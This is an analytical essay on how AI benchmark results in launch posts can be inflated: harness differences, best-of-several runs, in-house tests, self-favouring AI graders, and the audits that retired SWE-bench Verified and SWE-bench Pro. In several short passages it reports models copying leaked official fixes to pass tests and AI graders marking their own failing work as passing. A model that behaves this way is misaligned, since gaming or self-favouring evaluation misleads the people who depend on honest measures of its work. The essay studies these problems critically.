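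The standard harness isn't neutral either. It disadvantages models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning, and it doesn't resemble any product OpenAI sells. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a good reason to keep the harness for measuring progress towards such an AI, but the harness is less helpful for predicting how well Astra will work in Codex.

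Some customers, though, get performance closer to the standard result. OpenAI still offers an older programming interface, and it has advised developers to switch to the newer one and turn on both settings. A company whose software still uses the old interface may find Astra noticeably worse at long tasks than the launch post suggests.

So a special harness seems fair if ordinary customers can use it, it also works on tasks its builders haven't seen, and any rivals in the same table had their own developers' equivalent. Astra's 99.9% meets the first condition and probably the second, but the table doesn't meet the third. The o3 preview doesn't meet the first, because customers couldn't get it.

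Safety measures can also make the product behave differently from the tested system. OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards. The released version refuses to create even a proof-of-concept attack. OpenAI had good reason to test the unrestricted model, because it wanted to know how dangerous the model could be. But a security team that bought Astra because of that score would find that the product wouldn't do the work the test measured, at least until OpenAI loosened the safeguards for defenders, as it plans to do.

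In the same table, the scores for Claude Fable on ExploitGym and on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, come from Claude Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote. On ExploitGym, the substitution probably favors Anthropic by making Fable look more capable than the version most customers can use.

### Picking the best run

Even with the right model and a fair harness, a company can run a test several times and publish the highest score. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun evaluations under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe", and that doing so helps their marketing. OpenAI told Forlini that the scores in the Astra post are its best estimate, which doesn't fit well with its rule of publishing the highest score at any effort level.

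How much picking the best run inflates a score depends on how much the runs vary and how many there are. Suppose a model's true score is *μ*, and repeated runs vary around it with a standard deviation of *σ*, following the usual bell curve. The expected value of the best of *k* runs is then:

*E*(best of *k*) = *μ* + *d*ₖ*σ*, where *d*ₖ = *k* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a run lands below *x*. For *x* to be the best result, one of the *k* runs has to land there and the other *k* − 1 have to land below it, which is where the two factors come from. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain looks like this:

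| Number of runs | *d*ₖ | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The first few reruns add the most to a company's best score, so it doesn't need many to get ahead. Suppose two models are equally good, and one company publishes the best of five runs while the other publishes its only run. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the company with five runs will appear to have the better model five times out of six.

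Averaging the same five runs would have given a less impressive score but a better estimate than either company published. The average has no upward bias, and its standard error is 2/√5, or about 0.9 points.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is a small real example. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at "max" effort. The published post gave 99.9%, which matches the result at "high" effort. The five scores in the adapter, from low to max effort, were 98.0%, 98.4%, 99.9%, 98.4% and 98.6%. Scores don't rise steadily with effort, so the 99.9% is probably a slightly lucky run of a model whose usual score is nearer 98.7%. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting only once, which is understandable when each Astra run costs between about $17,000 and $50,000.

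The extra point hardly matters on a test where scores are already close to the maximum. It matters more on coding tests, where rivals are often only a point or two apart. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single run's score on such tests can shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Choosing among variants of a model is more complicated than rerunning the same one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the study of private testing on Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 4 points too high.

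In practice some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. The best of *k* variants will on average score *d*ₖ√(*τ*² + *σ*²) above the typical variant, and a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of that lead is real. If *τ* and *σ* are both 2 points, the best of 27 variants would lead by about 5.7 points on average, and half of that lead would be luck.

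When a company releases the variant that scored best, its users get the half of the gain that is real. Meta released a different variant from the one it had promoted, so people who downloaded Llama 4 couldn't count on even that half.

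## Does building a test favour the builder's own model?

A company can favour its own model when it builds a benchmark, even if it is trying to be fair. No published study has measured this advantage across many developers, which is a large gap in the evidence because about one in six of the benchmarks in 2025 launch posts were in-house. An independent rerun won't reveal the advantage, because using the same questions and grader will reproduce the favourable score. Researchers have mostly measured one source of the advantage, AI graders' preference for their own answers, and found that it is strong in some models and absent in others.

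### How an advantage can arise by accident

Companies often base in-house tests on what their customers ask for, and customers adapt to the model they use. Someone who finds that it handles spreadsheets badly will probably stop giving it spreadsheets, so a sample of real requests will contain too many tasks the model already does well. Engineers who build a test from those requests can favour their own model without doing anything wrong.

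Builders also try out draft questions on existing models and discard the easy ones, so scores on the finished test depend on whose models they use. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives an extreme example in which two models each solve half of all tasks. If the builder keeps only the tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look far better. The paper describes a related problem with Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that five particular models had all failed. This lowers those five models' scores relative to any new model's.

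A milder filter still makes the test harder for the models used in the filtering. Suppose five equally good models each fail 20% of the draft questions, independently of one another, and the builder keeps only the questions that at least one of them fails. The builder keeps 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the drafts. Each of the five models fails 0.20/0.67, or about 30%, of the remaining questions, while an equally good sixth model that wasn't used in the filtering still fails 20%.

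A company that filters questions with its own current model handicaps that model but benefits its next one. If the new model makes different mistakes, it will seem much better than the old one even when it is no better. Companies usually compare these two models in their launch posts.

The grader may also give the builder's model an advantage. An AI grader from the same model family may share the tested model's style and factual errors.

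Finally, the builder has more time to tune its model to the test. It can run unfinished models on the test for months and keep the training changes that raise the score, without training on the questions themselves. Rivals can't start until the builder releases the test, if it ever does. An advantage from tuning should therefore shrink in the months after release, but an advantage from the choice of tasks should last longer.

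### How to measure it

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

*S* = *m* + *t* + *h* + *e*

Here *m* is the strength of the model, *t* is the difficulty of the test (higher for an easier test) and *e* is chance. The term *h* is the own-test advantage, which counts only when the model's developer also built the test. Suppose companies A and B have each built a test and tried both models on both:

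| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 62 | 50 |
| B's model | 58 | 54 |

Each company can announce that its model wins by 4 points. Ignoring chance, subtracting B's score from A's on each test removes the difficulty of the test:

A's test: 62 − 58 = 4 = (*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ) + *h*

B's test: 50 − 54 = −4 = (*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ) − *h*

Adding the two lines gives *m*ᴬ = *m*ᴮ, so the models are equally strong. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2*h* = 8, so *h* is 4, and each company's entire lead comes from using its own test.

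This calculation assumes that both companies get the same advantage. A test from a neutral builder makes the assumption unnecessary. If A's model were 2 points ahead on the neutral test, A's advantage on its own test would be 2 points and B's advantage on its own test would be 6, so the average would still be 4.

However, four scores are too few for a reliable answer. If each has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of *h* is also 3 points, so an estimate of 4 could easily be due to chance. The calculation also fails when scores are near 100%, because a model cannot gain another 4 points.

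Even a precise estimate of *h* could include real skill as well as bias, because companies test what they train for. Suppose A sells to programmers and built a coding test, while B sells to hospitals and built a medical one. A's model may really be better at coding, and if so, a programmer who trusts A's test makes the right choice. To separate skill from bias, someone else has to write another coding test. If A's model leads by 4 points on A's test and by 3 on the other, then 3 of the 4 points reflect skill at coding and 1 comes from something peculiar to A's test. The 3 points would still mislead a reader who took A's test as a measure of general ability.

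### A test that its builder lost

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam looks at first like good evidence that building a test brings no advantage. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and made only about a fifth of them public. The questions come in closely related groups of four, and the main score requires a model to be right consistently, both across repeated attempts and across each group. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

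The top five models averaged 85.8% and the fifth scored 80.5%, so Neon scored between about 82% and 88%, at least 4 points behind Astra.

But a rival's win shows only that its real lead was larger than the own-test advantage, *h*. If GPT-6.2 Astra's real lead over Neon on easy questions were 12 points, Google could have had an own-test advantage of 5 points and still lost by 7. On ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness, Astra's lead over another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was even larger, at about 20 points.

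The way the researchers built the exam is a better reason to think it doesn't favour Google. They based its categories on AI models' mistakes that had spread widely on social media, rather than on requests to Google's products. They then kept a draft question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. One of Google's was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model that probably supplied many of the failures. If newer Gemini models have inherited some of its weaknesses, the filter worked against Google. The answers are also short and definite, so marking them depends little on the grader's preferences.

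The researchers wrote the draft questions in May and June 2026, months before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, so they couldn't have known which company would be ahead in November. Google published the test knowing that its own model hadn't come first. This shows that companies don't release only the tests they win, but it is little evidence of how many losing tests they withhold. Suppose developers' own models come first on half of all in-house tests, and developers publish all of those tests but only a fifth of the rest. Their models would then come first on 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, of the published tests, and readers would still see a rival win about one in six.

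Companies can also gain from publishing results in which a rival's model beats their own, because such results make the test look fair, which may lead other people to use it. Cursor also sells access to Claude, so it had little to lose when a Claude model set the record on its test.

### OpenAI's GDPval in outside hands

OpenAI's models have sometimes, but not always, led Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. This version, GDPval-AA, covers 44 occupations and gives every model the same harness, with web access and a command line. A judge compares pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 30-point lead wins about 54% of comparisons, and one with a 120-point lead wins about 67%.

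The first results below are from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the March results are from an archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

| Date (2026) | Best OpenAI model | Best other model | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | GPT-5.2 (1428) | Claude Opus 4.5 (1399) | +29 |
| March | GPT-5.4 (1667) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1633) | +34 |
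| April | GPT-5.5 (1777) | Claude Opus 4.7 (1753) | +24 |
| June | GPT-5.5 (1769) | Claude Opus 4.8 (1890) | −121 |

In April, Artificial Analysis still had GPT-5.5 narrowly ahead. By June, it had tested Claude Opus 4.8, which led by much more than OpenAI had in any of the earlier results. In late November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a score of 1866, and no OpenAI model in the top 15. Artificial Analysis may not have run OpenAI's newest models on that version, so their absence doesn't prove that they did badly.

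OpenAI may have lost its lead on GDPval because rivals catch up once they can tune for a test. Ordinary progress would explain the loss equally well, because Anthropic took the lead when it released a stronger model. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether OpenAI's models lost ground faster on GDPval than on tests that no model developer had built.

AA-Briefcase is a suitable comparison for GDPval because it tests similar office work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 91 private tasks. Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's models also hold the top two places there, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796. So Anthropic's recent success on GDPval seems to reflect real strength at office work, and OpenAI's choice of tasks hasn't stopped a rival from winning. Estimating *h* would require the gap between OpenAI and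 Anthropic on both tests, for models of the same age. OpenAI's models are not weak in general, since Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra second on its overall index in September, behind Claude Fable 5.1.

GDPval-AA uses a different harness and judge from OpenAI's, which also removes any advantage that OpenAI's versions might give its own models. It can therefore show only whether the tasks favour OpenAI. The first version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, so a judge's preference for its own answers can't explain whether OpenAI or Anthropic ranked higher.

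### Questions written by AI models

Some recent benchmarks contain questions written by AI models from several companies, so researchers can check whether each model scores higher on its own family's questions than on the rest. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents that use live software tools, and counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on all three attempts. On average, models scored just 0.5 points higher on tasks written by models from their own family.

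Individual models, however, showed large gaps in both directions. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, a gap of 25.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks, while MiniMax M3 did 19.0 points worse and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse.

These gaps mix *h* with *t*. GLM's tasks may have been easy for every model, in which case GLM gained nothing from having a model in its own family write them. Averaging over many families removes most of this problem, because easy tasks raise both the score of the family that wrote them and the scores of other families on tasks they didn't write. The average of 0.5 is therefore a better guide to *h* than any individual gap, though with gaps this large it could probably be off by several points. The individual gaps still matter for the ranking. Without its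 own family's tasks, GLM-5.1 falls from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the third-placed model.

*SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for matching versions of software packages, also found no significant own-family advantage. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on questions written by OpenAI's models than on those written by other companies' models, but that could be chance (p ≈ 0.10). The Claude models scored about 3 points higher on their own family's questions. Only Gemini's difference was significant, and it scored lower on its own family's questions (70.0%) than on the others (83.9%). Each family wrote only 60 questions, against 120 from the other families, so for a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points. A comparison this small would usually miss a 5-point advantage, which would be enough to change the order of models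 in a launch table.

These two benchmarks come closest to the design in the worked example, because several model families each wrote part of the same test. But they cover only the effect of writing the questions, since no company spent months tuning a model for its share of them and no marketing department decided what to include.

### Graders that prefer their own answers

AI graders often favour answers from their own model, although studies disagree about how much. In *League of LLMs* (2025), three OpenAI models gave answers from OpenAI models an average score of 79.94 and other answers 70.94. DeepSeek's models showed a gap of 0.85, which wasn't significant. The 9-point gap for OpenAI probably overstates the bias, because the OpenAI answers may have been better, as the paper acknowledges.

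*Play Favorites* (2025) used a statistical method that separates a grader's bias from the quality of the answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude graders also favoured answers from other models in their families. Older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly.

A simpler way to remove the quality of the answer is to have several graders rank the same one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

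self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places closer to first, out of eight, than the others did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. On simulated consultations with patients, the preference was about half as large. Giving the judges a list of criteria didn't remove it, and telling them who had written each answer reduced it only slightly.

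Hiding the names made little difference, which suggests a cause other than brand loyalty. A model that treats a certain drug as the correct treatment will recommend it when acting as a doctor and approve of it when acting as a judge. But Ansari and colleagues compared judges only with one another, so their measure doesn't show which models were right about the medicine.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models grade computer programs as well as medical answers. The grader read a program and predicted whether it would pass each of a set of tests, and the researchers checked the predictions by running the program. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have predicted a pass for its own program as for an unrelated model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

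GPT-5 made the right call 97% of the time, so its ratio compares small numbers of mistakes and sounds worse than it is. Errors by a strong programmer like GPT-5 are also harder to spot. When the researchers compared programs that were similarly hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups. That is still a strong preference, and it is plainly an error when the questions have definite answers.

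The most direct evidence about an in-house test comes from a study of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Pombal and colleagues had twelve models grade one another's answers against human-written criteria, and compared each model's grades with the majority vote of a panel of five. The figures below adjust for each grader's overall strictness.

| Grader | Extra points for its own answers |
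|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | −2.1 |

The twelve graders favoured themselves by an average of 1.4 points, or 0.5 without the smallest Gemma model. Five of the twelve marked themselves slightly low. The true preferences may be somewhat larger, since five of the graders were also on the panel that set the reference marks.

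A bonus of 4.6 points would decide many comparisons between leading models, but developers don't have to let a model grade its own answers. For its GPT-6 Astra launch post, OpenAI used the older GPT-5.4 to grade answers on HealthBench Professional, so the concern there is whether a grader favours related models. In Pombal's data, GPT-5 marked gpt-oss-120b about 1.5 points too low, and gpt-oss-120b marked GPT-5 about 2 points too low. This conflicts with what *Play Favorites* found for GPT models on other tasks, and nobody has tested GPT-5.4 and Astra as a pair. OpenAI's choice of grader makes the result worth checking, but doesn't justify subtracting 5 points from it.

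Replacing a developer's own grader with another company's can make the scores less accurate. The small Gemma model marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points, a larger error than GPT-5 made in its own favour. Weak graders seem to miss what is good about strong answers. A panel of capable graders from different companies is safer. In Pombal's experiments with instruction-following, such a panel reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

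Self-preference doesn't always affect a benchmark's conclusions. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three leading models as a panel of graders and also tested them. It found no strong tendency for graders to score models from their own families more generously, and the comparison between models stayed much the same under most ways of grading. The comparison did change when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader, and that model also agreed least with human markers.

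### What a proper estimate would take

To estimate *h* across the industry, someone would have to run many developers' in-house tests on many developers' models, in the same harness and with graders that don't favour any of them. The number of scores needed isn't unreasonable. Suppose six developers each supply five tests, and the researcher runs one model from each developer on all 30, for 180 scores in total. If scores vary by about 5 points around what the simple sum predicts, because of chance and because some models just happen to suit some tests, the standard error of *h* is:

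5 / √(5 × (6 − 1)) = 1 point

An average advantage of 3 points would be easy to detect. Baack and colleagues found 36 in-house benchmarks in one year of launch posts, so there are enough tests to choose from.

The main obstacle to measuring this bias is access. Anyone can run HealthBench or GDPval today, but only OpenAI can run its "Internal Database Migration Tasks". A study limited to public tests could easily underestimate the bias, since companies may be more willing to release tests they expect to withstand scrutiny. The researcher would also need outside tests on the same subjects, to separate bias from specialisation, and scores from several dates after each test's release, to see whether the owner's lead shrinks as rivals begin to tune their models for it.

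Tests that a company built and then dropped after seeing the results would be the hardest to count, because outsiders would need the company to announce each test before running any models on it.

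## Who gains when a benchmark is revised or retired

A company can help its own models by revising or dropping a benchmark, but the best-documented cases from 2026 show little sign that companies did so. Cognition's own model fell from third place to sixth when the company rewrote its coding test. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified over faults that seem to be real, but it never published the list of faulty tasks, so nobody else can work out which models' scores the faults had lowered.

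### SWE-bench Verified from launch to retirement

SWE-bench Verified is a revised version of SWE-bench, an academic benchmark from 2023 that took its problems from the histories of 12 Python projects. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to judge risk under its Preparedness Framework, but found that the tests used to grade solutions were "often overly specific", according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Together with the SWE-bench team, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers reviewing each one, and in August 2024 it published the 500 it kept.

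Removing tasks that reject correct solutions raises models' scores. A company worried about dangerous models wants to avoid underestimating them, and so does a company selling models, so readers can't tell from the higher scores which motive mattered more.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held it, about a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its older o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. In 26, they checked for something the description hadn't mentioned, and the other seven had assorted problems.

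One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name will fail. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

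The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the test. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, which is only 2.7 points, or about 13 tasks, above the record at the time. With so little room left, the benchmark was no longer much use for ranking the leading models.

Models can score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task comes from. An Anthropic model later scored 93.9% on the benchmark, which means it failed about 30 tasks and must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the fixes, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

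OpenAI had good evidence that models remembered some fixes. It gave GPT-5 the description and official fix for each task, and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to get another model to recite them. A third model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. From a snippet of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well, so contamination affected models from all three companies, and OpenAI says it first noticed the problem in its own. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so it's unclear how many points contamination added to their scores.

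### Auditing only the failures

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and an audit of failed tasks can find only one of them. Let *T* be the share of tasks a model really solves, *n* the share where the grader rejects a correct solution, and *p* the share where it accepts a wrong one. Then:

published score = *T* − *n* + *p*

OpenAI reviewed the tasks that a strong model often failed, and *n* is among those. Most of *p* would be among the other 362 tasks, which nobody reviewed. An audit like this can only raise scores, as in the example of the invented company Tern.

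Looking at failed tasks was still a reasonable way for OpenAI to find out whether models were running into a ceiling. It would be a mistake to treat the result as an estimate of the test's total error, or to delete the 82 tasks and publish a "corrected" score.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four project maintainers whether they would accept solutions that the automatic grader had passed. They would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three projects supply 95 of its 500 tasks. A maintainer can reject working code because it is badly written or ignores the project's conventions, so the rejection rate overstates *p*. Still, the result suggests that an audit of successes would have found many to remove.

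OpenAI also started its audit from the failures of an OpenAI model. If different companies' models fail for different reasons, an audit that starts from one company's failures will find the faults that hurt that company. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, but the first solves none of the 82 faulty tasks and the second solves 31. Deleting the faulty tasks would turn their tie into a lead of more than 7 points for the first model, which would score 400/418, or 95.7%, while the second would score 369/418, or 88.3%.

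OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. It didn't delete the tasks its audit found flawed, so the audit raised nobody's published score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the engineers' judgements or calculate how each model does on the sound tasks. Epoch AI had earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", putting it at 5 to 10%, compared with OpenAI's 16.4%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed".

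### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, the test OpenAI recommended instead. It has a similar design, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new test on its public dashboard because models were nearing the limit of the old one.

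Scores on SWE-bench Pro started far lower, which gave every developer room to show progress again. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and during that time several organisations examined how the test was graded.

Datacurve, which built the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit in May 2026 that avoided the one-sided design. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 tasks at random from each of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro and ran ten model configurations on them three times. An AI judge then decided whether each solution worked, regardless of the official grader's result. SWE-bench Pro's grader accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's.

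If those rates held for every model, a model that really solves a share *T* of the tasks would get a score of:

0.76*T* + 0.085(1 − *T*) = 0.085 + 0.675*T*

The two kinds of mistake cancel out for a weak model that solves 26% of tasks, but a model that solves 80% would score only 62.5%. The mistakes would also shrink the differences between models, so a real lead of 10 points would look like about 7.

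But even a perfect model would score only 76% under this formula, and the record is 80.3%, so the rates can't be right for the strongest models. One reason is the small sample. Datacurve had 900 attempts per benchmark but only 30 tasks, and if a faulty grader affects every attempt at a task equally, a rate of 24% has a standard error of about 8 points. Another reason is the leak that Cursor found, which let models look up the official fix. A copied fix passes even a test that rejects every other correct solution, so models that copy gain an advantage when grading is too strict.

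OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of "about 30%" of all tasks and withdrew its recommendation, four and a half months after making it.

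This audit was less one-sided than the first. One of its four categories covers tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it to be in 4.1%. But the reviewers saw only flagged tasks, so there is no way to know how often they would have called a sound task broken, or how many broken tasks the filter missed.

If about 219 tasks are broken and the highest-scoring model fails only 144 tasks, it must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. Those passes are as doubtful as the failures, since some probably came from lenient tests and some from copied fixes.

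Most of the organisations that criticised SWE-bench Pro had something to gain from its decline. Datacurve had DeepSWE, Cursor had its own benchmark, OpenAI had in-house coding tests, and Cognition launched FrontierCode, claiming it makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading tests. But they used different methods, and all found serious problems. Artificial Analysis, which has no model to sell, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. So OpenAI's decision looks justified, whatever its other motives.

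### Comparing scores before and after

To see whether a revision helped anyone, a reader needs scores for the same models on both versions. Some organisations provide these scores, but others don't.

| Change | Made by | Old and new scores available? | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, retirement | OpenAI | No scores without the faulty tasks | Unknown |
| FrontierMath, version 2 | Epoch AI | Yes, for a selection of models | Broadly unchanged |
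| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Yes, for eight models | Cognition's model fell from third to sixth |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | OpenAI | Yes, for its own models | No rivals in the comparison |
| SWE-bench Verified, new harness | Epoch AI | Only new runs on the default graph | Not reported |

FrontierMath is a good test case for outside influence because Epoch AI makes no models, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set.

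In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human checks, was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The share was slightly lower among the hardest problems, at 19 of 50 (38%).

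Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the audit and the order of the models stayed much the same. Even a balanced audit would be expected to raise scores generally here. A wrong answer key to a hard mathematics problem rejects every correct answer, but accepts a wrong one only if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Software tests are different because an incomplete test can accept many kinds of wrong solution.

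A smaller correction five months earlier had helped only OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults in two of the hardest problems. The grader for the first problem was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded models' existing answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The second problem was itself wrong, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Only two of the GPT-5.2 versions solved it. The tier has 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2.1 percentage points, and the two versions that solved both gained about 4.

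That is a documented benefit to the company that paid for the test, but it's weak evidence of favouritism. Epoch AI applied the same procedure to other companies' models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 19%. A strong model is also more likely than a weak one to have solved a problem that no model got credit for. It's unclear how Epoch AI found these two faults. If someone found them by investigating OpenAI's failures, faults that hurt other companies may have gone unnoticed until the full review in June.

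Epoch AI has kept the page for the old version of FrontierMath online, marked as old and with its changelog, so anyone who finds a FrontierMath score in an old launch post can still see which problems and settings it referred to.

### Cognition's revision

Cognition is the only model developer in the table that published old and new scores for its rivals' models as well as its own. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort.

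| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

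The new version draws on 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also has 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to score at all. Many of these concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, a good solution should fix both.

A company trying to protect its own model would be unlikely to make these changes. Cognition's SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and is 18.9 points behind on the new one. Most of SWE-2's weakness on the new tasks probably comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make it. Kimi K3's score fell by almost the same amount, and SWE-2's lead over it was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The gains from Cognition's training therefore seem to have carried over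 to the new tasks, which would be unlikely if Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old test.

The timing helped Cognition more than the scores did. Cognition launched SWE-2 on 10 September, and *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) led with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, "within one point of Fable 5.1". The harder version came out less than seven weeks later. Given how long the benchmark's contributors spend on each task, Cognition was probably already preparing the new test when it launched the model, though it hasn't said whether it had any scores by then. Careful readers of the launch post could have seen a warning in the results on Terminal-Bench 4, an outside benchmark, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

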